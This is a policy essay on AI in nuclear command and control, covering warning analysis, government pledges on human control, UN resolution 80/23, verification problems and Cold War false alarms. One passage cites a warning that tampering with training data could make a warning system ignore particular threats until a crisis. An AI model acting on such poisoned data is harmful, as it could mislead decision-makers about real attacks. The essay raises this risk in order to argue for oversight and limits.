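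Better routing of orders may be the AI function that helps a cautious president most. If he trusts that an order will still get through after an attack, he has less reason to give one beforehand. Yarynich claimed much the same benefit for Perimeter, but better routing provides it without passing authority to officers in a bunker.

Software might also look for signs that an order was forged and warn the crew that received it. Its designers would have to decide whether the warning only prompted the crew to check with the command centre or blocked the order. A mistaken prompt would cause some delay, while a mistaken block could prevent a valid launch. Blocking orders would also give the software a veto that neither Congress nor the military has.

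Rerouting carries a less obvious risk, which Hays rates as medium. Software that reorganised the network during an attack might disconnect some decision-makers, and authority would in effect pass to those still on the line. Advisers had already missed calls in exercises, and a routing tool that prioritised the fastest connection could make this worse. The tool would need instructions about which people must be on the call, as well as which machines must be connected.

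### Monitoring weapons and their custody

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, published a strategy in 2024 for using AI in their design, manufacture and maintenance. According to Saalman, it also covers stockpile surveillance, the regular inspection of weapons as they age. The AI would advise engineers and maintenance crews, perhaps by listing parts likely to fail. It would affect a president only indirectly, through more accurate reports of how many weapons worked.

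Hays puts routine monitoring of this kind in his lowest risk category. Shanahan thinks AI will be highly valuable in warhead design and in weapon safety and security.

Officials have published much less about using AI to keep track of custody. In principle, software could compare door records, seals, alarms and vehicle positions, and alert both the custodians and the central leadership if a warhead moved without an order. This would suit a state that stores its warheads separately from their delivery systems. A leader who could see that every warhead was still in its depot would have less reason to fear a rogue unit, and officers could object to an unexplained movement before anyone had a complete weapon. But a live record of every warhead's position would be valuable to a spy, and a small arsenal that relies on secrecy might be safer without such a record.

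A president who had waited for impact would also need monitoring after the attack, to know which weapons and communication links survived. Hays thinks AI could estimate this sooner by combining satellite, radar and intercepted signals, which would make waiting less risky. He also reports that work on the American system for detecting nuclear explosions has lagged, even though anyone who waits for physical proof of an attack depends on it.

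The same techniques can track a rival's weapons. Shanahan considers this one of the most destabilising uses of AI, because a country has more reason to fire first if it thinks its hidden submarines or mobile launchers have been found. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, raised the same fear about American surveillance of Chinese and Russian missiles. The surveillance would only have to make retaliation doubtful, not find every launcher. But the report also argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, much as American supporters argue about warning data.

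### Who would get the saved minutes

Supporters hope that faster analysis would give the president longer to think. Suppose the silo missiles can escape an attack only if the president orders their launch within 12 minutes of the first warning. If analysis takes six minutes, the president has six left to decide. If software cuts the analysis to three, at least four things could happen to the three minutes saved.

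| Use of the saved minutes | Minutes before the deadline | Analysis and checking | Left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president keeps them | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Officers wait for another sensor | 12 | 6 | 6, with better evidence |
| Planners set an earlier deadline | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| The enemy moves its missiles closer | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The saving may be smaller than this. On Blair's figures, the warning crews have only three minutes for their first assessment, so software could save at most that much at this step. Some of the wait is also physical, because software cannot bring the missile into a radar's view any sooner. It might lead a crew to act without the radar, and Hays warns that automation could save time in this way, by skipping the sensors that should confirm the first report. The president would then have more time to decide but less evidence. Getting people onto the call faster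 might be a safer way to save time.

Whether the president gets to use the minutes AI saves depends first on why there is a deadline. Planners who need to launch silo missiles before warheads land on them will want a margin for delays, and the saved minutes are an obvious source. If enough weapons and commanders can survive an attack, the president does not have to meet that deadline, and planners gain little by moving it earlier. AI is therefore most likely to give extra time to decide to the governments that need it least.

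The written procedure also matters, because it could either guarantee the president a minimum time and let everything else vary, or require officers to have the order ready as early as possible. Cotton's promise to speed up human decisions is consistent with either. Conventional programmes set a discouraging precedent. Hays describes Pentagon projects that use AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, so the armed forces act sooner with the time they save. But Blair reports that Strategic Command starts its launch procedure early to give the president extra minutes, which suggests that its planners value giving him time. Hays recommends putting resilience ahead of speed.

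An adversary could also eliminate the three minutes, even if no American planner chose to give them up. If Russia or China believed that AI had made an American response quicker, it might move missile submarines closer or speed up its own procedures.

Faster analysis could even create a deadline for leaders who had none. If a country needs 20 minutes to interpret a warning and the missiles arrive in 15, its leaders have to wait for impact. If software cut the analysis to five minutes, they could launch on warning, but they would have less than ten minutes to decide. This possibility matters most for states such as China that are still building their warning systems.

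Exercises could show how any time saved by an AI tool was used. Before and after introducing a tool, Strategic Command could record how much time the person playing the president had for the decision and how many advisers spoke. It has not said publicly how it would divide any time saved.

### How far integration has gone

Most of the US military's work on AI is outside nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They noted some progress, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. But they said the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that nuclear specialists seemed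 to wonder why they should take up AI when they already had so many other problems.

AI can influence nuclear decisions even when nuclear AI is a low priority. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter indirectly through neighbouring systems. The Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and communications networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about Chinese troop movements, and that summary might end up in a nuclear briefing with no mention of the model. By then, the people being briefed may not have time to ask where it came from.

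Saalman's survey of February 2026 compares three countries, using official documents alongside technical, media and industry reports.

| Country | Official information | Other reports | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strategic Command's general plans, and a strategy for AI in stockpile work | AI in equipment diagnostics, maintenance and planning, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories | Which warning and planning tools are in use, and at what stage |
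| China | Broad aims for early warning and command, with few operational details | Work on combining data from several radars and on predicting the course of hypersonic weapons | Whether any of this serves nuclear command, and where human control applies |
| India | Very little on nuclear uses | AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles and in ship-management systems, including for nuclear vessels | Whether AI has any role in nuclear command |

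The American row is the most detailed partly because Washington publishes the most, so the detail does not show that the United States is furthest ahead. Many of the entries are also only possibilities. Saalman writes that Chinese bombers "may have" some automated decision aids, and that reports do not always explain what the AI in a system does. A Chinese military contract awarded in 2020 for an "early warning" platform concerned cyber threats, not missiles. India's defence ministry published a long list of military AI projects in 2022 without using the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman.

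The survey leaves out the other six nuclear-armed states, including Russia. Media reports that Russia uses AI in Perimeter remain unconfirmed. Even in the United States, the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what test an AI tool would have to pass before a warning crew could rely on it. Shanahan would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

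## The case for binding limits on AI in nuclear command

American officials who want AI advice in nuclear command promise that a person will always make the final decision. Supporters of binding limits think this promise protects too little, because a false report of an attack from software could still lead a president to order a strike and start a nuclear war by mistake. They therefore want limits on the earlier steps too, where software detects, assesses and summarises.

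Advocates of binding limits fear that an AI error could lead to a nuclear launch even when people take every step the procedure reserves for them. In a hypothetical case, a program combines satellite and radar data and reports with high confidence that 40 missiles are flying towards the United States, when there are none. The officers on the conference call see only the combined estimate and pass it on. The president believes it, chooses an option from the prepared list and reads out his code, and the crews launch.

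In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams asks what human control could mean if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped events up so much that they need it to keep pace. She points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which affect how leaders read a warning. Commercial firms drive the technology, and their engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations. Many nuclear officers do not understand advanced AI, so both groups could miss a fault in how AI interacts with nuclear operations.

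The president can reject a false report only if something gives him grounds to doubt it, such as the separate sensor readings that Hays wants software to preserve. An enemy may also have planted the error. RSIS, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, warns that tampering with training data could make a system ignore particular threats, and that the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. A designer who expects the president to catch mistakes also has less reason to make them easy for him to detect.

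Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, makes the case for keeping people in the process in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. Drawing on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, he argues that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to think again. People supply these partly through their faults, because doubt and fear make them hesitate over an alarm that their instructions tell them to report. He also thinks AI copes badly with new situations because it lacks a grasp of cause and effect. Some of his evidence is dated, such as GPT-4's failure to explain its own reasoning. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, though they haven't learned from a real nuclear war either.

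Orlando would allow AI in data analysis and intelligence and keep it out of the launch decision, but his reasons support a stricter rule. If preventing a mistaken war depends on an officer's doubts, software that gives him a confident answer and hides the evidence weakens that protection, even if it has no connection to the launch equipment.

He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a ban on AI launch decisions, but he thinks this uncertainty may help deter attacks. An attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic should be more careful, as they would be with a leader who seemed mad enough to do anything. This benefit is doubtful, because a rival who suspects an automatic system may also fear that it will malfunction, which adds a reason to strike first.

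### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected official pledges on human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The table applies each main text to the false report of 40 missiles, as if the government concerned had received that report. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording, and the governments might dispute them.

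| Text | Key words | Would the false report break the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | Possibly |
| US report to the 2026 review conference | "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Probably not |
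| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | No |
| Russian report to the 2026 review conference | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human judgement | Arguably |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" for human beings | No |
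| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
| Pakistan's comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Arguably |

Biden and Xi addressed only the decision to use the weapons, which a person controlled completely in this case. The 2022 paper, which the three governments submitted to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement that recognises five states as nuclear powers, goes further. It requires human "control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it, and a warning assessment clearly informs one. An official could still argue that the officer who read the estimate aloud was involved, but a critic would reply that he had no control because he could not check it. The three governments and Pakistan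 endorsed the closing document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeated the paper's phrase about informing and executing.

American wording has since become looser. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a policy statement, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its report of May 2026, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but drops the reference to all critical actions. The older text required a person at each important step in preparing the president's information, while the newer one might require only a single person somewhere in that work. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation of the same policy, and the drafters may have intended no change.

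Section 1638 is the only statute among these texts. The clause that the Arms Control Association quotes makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The clause concerns how decisions are carried out, so it addresses software that fires missiles by itself but not software that misleads the president, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

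Britain promises "political" control "at all times". This rules out control by a machine or by a general acting alone, but a prime minister deceived by a false report would still have political control. France's 2026 report refers back to the 2022 joint paper. China's white paper calls for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions", but the launch in this example was authorised. The phrase India's foreign secretary used at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", could cover more decisions than the others, such as an order to take warheads out of storage.

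Pakistan's word "meaningful" could cover the false report, because a leader who cannot check what he is told arguably has no meaningful control. In December 2024, however, Russia told the UN that international agreements should not use "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases, because they have no clear definition in international law. Russia's objection is fair, but its own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer. A treaty would need one phrase that both governments accepted, and they already disagree about "meaningful".

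Violations of a rule about equipment can be found earlier than violations of a pledge about the decision. Nobody can show that a government has broken the Biden–Xi pledge until it has handed over a launch decision to a machine. If a rule required the screen to show every sensor's reading separately, an inspector could find a violation years before any crisis. The example may still seem an unfair test of these promises, since an old radar with a faulty component could also deceive a president without breaking any of them, and no government can promise never to be wrong.

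### The vote on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), officially resolution 80/23, is worded more broadly than any of the national pledges. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. The demand applies to the whole system, so an unsupervised warning program would violate it even if the president made the launch decision himself. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to tell other governments how they carry this out, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", and the resolution has no legal force.

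Even this wording may leave out the program in the example. Su, Wan and colleagues explain in a SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), that the American definition of NC3 includes the systems for monitoring events and planning a response. In China the term refers mainly to the software used in technical systems for command and control, so a Chinese official could sincerely think the resolution has little to do with early-warning satellites.

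On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The first six have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and China, abstained.

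Their reasons differed, according to RSIS. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution did not cover risks outside command systems or account for how much nuclear states differ in the way they run these systems and in what they make public about them.

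France and Britain thus voted against a text that quotes their own promise. The preamble takes note of their policy of human control over actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". It credits the United States only with the narrower Biden–Xi formula, although Washington had also signed the 2022 paper. The two votes are not necessarily hypocritical, because a government can keep a promise and still oppose a resolution that describes only the dangers of AI in nuclear command. The opportunities mentioned in the preamble concern the verification of disarmament, not better warning.

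American opposition to international rules goes beyond the nuclear resolution. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a more general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor in 2025. The American delegation said the successor risked being a first step towards "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. It did not raise that objection to the nuclear resolution, but it presumably would to a treaty on nuclear AI.

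Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for autumn 2026. Public reports do not yet show whether anything came of it. RSIS had expected the resolution's main benefit to be a regular place on the agenda, which would let governments gradually work out what human control and oversight require.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China took the matter up again when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The Chinese account included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", a phrase that does not mention nuclear weapons.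 The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but Chinese statements in English have continued to call it AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a television interview that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that super intelligence (SI) should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he rephrased this, saying that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

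Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 pledge, applying to conventional as well as nuclear operations, but it is weaker. Biden and Xi promised human control, while Bessent spoke of human involvement, which could mean just one officer pressing a button on a computer's advice. His first sentence even implies that the machine makes the decision and a person takes some part in it. The president who believed in the 40 missiles would meet the terms of every version.

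The Chinese accounts do not confirm the specific promise. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Romanian site HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives much the same sentence from the Chinese summary. In both passages Xi recommends a general principle, and neither mentions military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and Washington had not yet published its own account.

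Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On the day of the talks, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed worldwide rules. The evidence for the detailed promise is therefore an interview with one American minister.

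The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points and does not mention AI. In the last point, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that this dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

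Neither government has explained how the Trump–Xi understanding will work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's reported remarks do not specify which actions count as major, how much a person must take part or how anyone would monitor compliance. A launch would obviously be a major action, but it is unclear whether raising the alert level or bringing warheads out of storage would be. This matters because a computer-generated recommendation to disperse weapons could start the mutual alarm that Schelling described, long before anyone ordered a launch. The governments also have not said whether the understanding replaces the 2024 pledge or adds to it.

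### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms-control inspectors have mostly counted physical objects, such as silos, which stay in place, and warheads, which take a crane and a truck to remove. Software is easier to swap, so a computer can run a permitted program while inspectors are in the building and a forbidden one an hour after they leave. A digital fingerprint could prove that a file had not changed since the last visit, but not that this file was producing the president's briefing.

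Inspection would also expose the system to a rival. To check that a warning program left room for human judgement, foreign inspectors would have to study how it treats each sensor, which is what an enemy would need to know to deceive it. Governments keep nuclear command systems isolated and secret partly for this reason, and RSIS observes that this secrecy makes it harder to be sure the AI inside them is sound.

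Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell how a trained model will respond to an untested situation, because it contains no written rule for them to read. Su and colleagues quote a similar worry from Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyber policy, who thinks that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt its decisions in an emergency. And if AI enters nuclear command through ordinary intelligence networks, as Shanahan expects, inspectors who examine only the nuclear systems would miss it.

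The narrow pledges are hardly easier to verify. Former Soviet officials who had worked on Perimeter still disagreed in the 1990s about whether it could launch by itself. If insiders could not agree on whether a person made the final decision, a foreign government is unlikely to be able to determine this for a newer system.

A limit can be binding without a treaty. Congress could turn the policy in section 1638 into a prohibition and extend it to warning and assessment. Inspectors with security clearances could then examine the software without revealing it to Russia or China. The law would bind only the United States, but it would protect Americans against a mistaken American launch whatever Russia and China did. It would not protect anyone against a false assessment in Moscow. Congress would also have to impose it on a military that prefers to choose its own tools.

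### Fail-safe reviews and confidence-building

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state periodically carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent examinations of its nuclear and related systems. The reviews are meant to find ways in which an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. This proposal is less ambitious than a ban and does not depend on foreign inspectors.

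Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. Reviewers who accounted for AI would have to trace where machine-produced assessments enter the process and who could challenge them. In the 40-missile case, they might have found that the officers' screen no longer showed the satellite and radar readings separately.

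A review protects a government only if the government acts on the findings. Those findings would probably be secret, so a rival would learn that a review had happened but not whether anyone had fixed the faults. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find in a country where everyone who understands the command system works for it. A law could strengthen the reviews by forbidding the military to connect a new AI tool to the warning system until independent reviewers had approved it. The review would then be a binding limit on AI in the earlier steps, though only within one country.

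Lonergan recommends confidence-building measures between governments, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to disclose more about their activities and communicate more easily. She includes the September dialogue and incident channel in this category because neither has any means of enforcement or verification. Such a channel might help if American software falsely reported a Chinese launch, because officials in Washington could ask Beijing about it. Both sides would have to answer quickly and believe each other, and the channel would not help if nobody thought to question the report. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange due by November.

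Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying which AI features they find destabilising. They could then agree on principles for accountability, safety and reliability testing, and back these with technical standards and oversight. This would at least require governments to say which actions a person must control, which they have not clearly done. Two rivals might agree, for example, that combining sensor data without showing the separate readings was dangerous for both. Each would then have its own reason to stop the practice, even though it could not be sure that the other had stopped.

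### The cost to warning

Defenders of AI in warning systems object that limits would block tools that make a mistaken launch less likely. France, Britain and the United States made this objection to resolution 80/23, and it has some merit. A program that recognised reflected sunlight would spare the president some false alarms. Su and colleagues, who are wary of AI in nuclear command, accept that it could detect an attack sooner, which might give leaders more time to respond.

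A general ban on AI could also leave a worse system in place. RSIS counts only software trained on data as AI in this field. A law based on that definition would permit a crude alarm threshold from the 1970s but prohibit a trained program that made half as many errors.

Governments may also fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Su and colleagues think this fear and the fear of falling behind a rival could push states to adopt AI faster. Such a government would be reluctant to accept limits on its warning software when it could not check a rival's. This objection is strongest for a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike.

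Supporters of limits can answer concerns about losing useful tools by restricting what the software may replace. The software could filter data and flag suspicious tracks, as long as officers still saw the separate readings and nobody treated its estimate as independent confirmation. This would keep most of the benefit but lose some speed, because people would need time to examine the readings the software had combined.

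The limits' effect on the risk of a mistaken launch depends on the president's behaviour as well as the software's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that one false alarm reaches the president every ten years and he would act on one in a hundred. The chance of a mistaken launch is then one in 1,000 each year. A tool that cut the false alarms to one every 50 years would reduce this to one in 5,000, if he remained as sceptical. But suppose the remaining false alarms looked so convincing that he would act on one in ten. The yearly chance would rise to one in 500, double the original figure, even though the software had removed four false alarms out of five. The tool makes a mistaken launch less likely only if he would act on fewer than one in 20 of the false alarms that remain.

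## Whether waiting exposed false alarms, 1960 to 1995

Very few leaders have faced a convincing false alarm, so nobody can say how sceptical a president would be of one. Boris Yeltsin may be the only leader who had his launch equipment switched on in front of him during a false alarm, in January 1995. In the other best-known cases, officers or advisers dismissed the warning before it reached anyone who could authorise a launch. Supporters of delay treat these episodes as evidence that a short wait can prevent a war. Officials who ran the American system concluded that its people and cross-checks were already catching the mistakes.

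### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up "echoes from the moon" and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return as an echo. An echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about a thirtieth of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the equipment matches the moon's echo to a later pulse, the moon seems far closer than it is.

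The Archive writes that people quickly understood the report to be false. It does not say how many minutes this took, or mention any alert of the bombers or step towards an authorisation. Waiting would have shown whether the report was true in any case, because missiles from the Soviet Union would have landed within about half an hour.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture reached the Pentagon's war room and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a memo to President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended passing the memo on, though he thought it added little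 to what Carter had already heard (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*).

According to Brown, a simulated attack had entered the live warning display by mistake. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which is one level below the conference that brings in the president. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference declared the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

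According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. But according to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded within eight minutes that an attack was under way. One of them has probably reversed the meaning, and Brown's account agrees with the Foundation's.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews did and that bomber crews ran to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert. He had a motive to reassure Carter, but he was writing within two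 weeks of the event to a president who could have checked. Later writers may have mixed in events from the following June, when bomber crews did start their engines.

Newspapers reported that an operator had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because engineers had been testing software on NORAD's computer and the simulated attack moved to the live display in a way they could not reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

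### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the spring of 1980 a 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 28 May this lasted six seconds, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and nobody acted on it.

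Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, described what followed in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC rang NORAD, which had detected no launches, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The screen then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut the engines down and stay on board. A few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's war room began to receive false readings too, and one screen, probably there, then showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

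All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD could not see the error because it had no display of the data it was sending to the other posts.

The alarm nevertheless continued for half an hour. About 24 minutes after the first reading, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off measures to protect the command system, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. The president's emergency aircraft had taxied into position earlier and stopped there, according to a fact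 sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defense secretary. Waiting exposed the error quickly, but alert measures continued after it was found.

Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Engineers had installed a program to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not work immediately, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message to one that did not resemble an attack warning. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers.

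Hart and Goldwater thought the country had not been close to nuclear war. No warning had ever led to a conference that included the president. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it played no direct part in a decision to retaliate. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irreversible action.

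Scott Sagan has argued that officials were too confident, because the same fault could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences supports him on the tests. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The predicted path of one looked unusual enough for American officers to call a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed hundreds of missiles. The officers could not have dismissed the display because no sensor had detected anything, and would have had to notice that the screens showed far more missiles than the satellites had detected.

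The precautions also carried a risk. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### The night calls to the White House

In one story from these months, an American official came much closer to asking for a nuclear strike. Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later head of the CIA, wrote in 1996 that Brzezinski had told him about being woken at three in the morning by Odom, who reported that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he waited for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter,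 Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

Gates attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes, which would date the calls to November 1979, and the National Security Archive accepts that date. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association gave two different dates in late 2019. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), published by Inter Press Service, dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), published the next month in the association's magazine, dates it to 3 June 1980.

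The June alarm fits the story better than the November one. It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, so a call at three is plausible. SAC's screen showed first 200 missiles and then 2,020, which together come close to the story's 2,200, while the Archive gives 1,400 for November. The June alarm also lasted about half an hour, leaving more time for three telephone calls than the November alarm, which officers dismissed in six minutes. Odom listened to the conference on 3 June, because he wrote that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it eerie.

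In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski about an earlier call, which the Pentagon had made to him at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) One of three radars on the west coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar was tracking a piece of a rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Odom thought the duty officer should have started a call that included Brzezinski and Brown.

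Gates's account is a second-hand memory from more than 15 years later, and it may combine two or three nights. If its main point is true, Brzezinski was a minute away from waking President Carter when a check of the other sensors stopped him. If he had woken Carter, the president would still have had to hear the evidence and choose an option before authorising anything.

### Petrov's five missiles, September 1983

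In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. The computer reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, and then of four more. Petrov judged that it was a false alarm and kept to that view as the number rose. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was the small number of missiles, since he expected a real American attack to be a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Those radars could detect a missile only some minutes after its launch, so the absence of a detection became stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passed.

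Investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches, according to an article kept by the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of failures in automated systems. Ground radar was an independent check because reflected sunlight could not have produced a matching track on it.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), that nobody could have corrected his mistake if he had made one. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Business Insider that Petrov had acted bravely, but that it was unclear whether he had prevented a war, because the satellites were only one of several layers in the Soviet system. In another article in the AI Incident Database, Blair describes the Soviet system at the time as expecting an attack, ready to retaliate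 very quickly and "very nervous and prone to mistakes".

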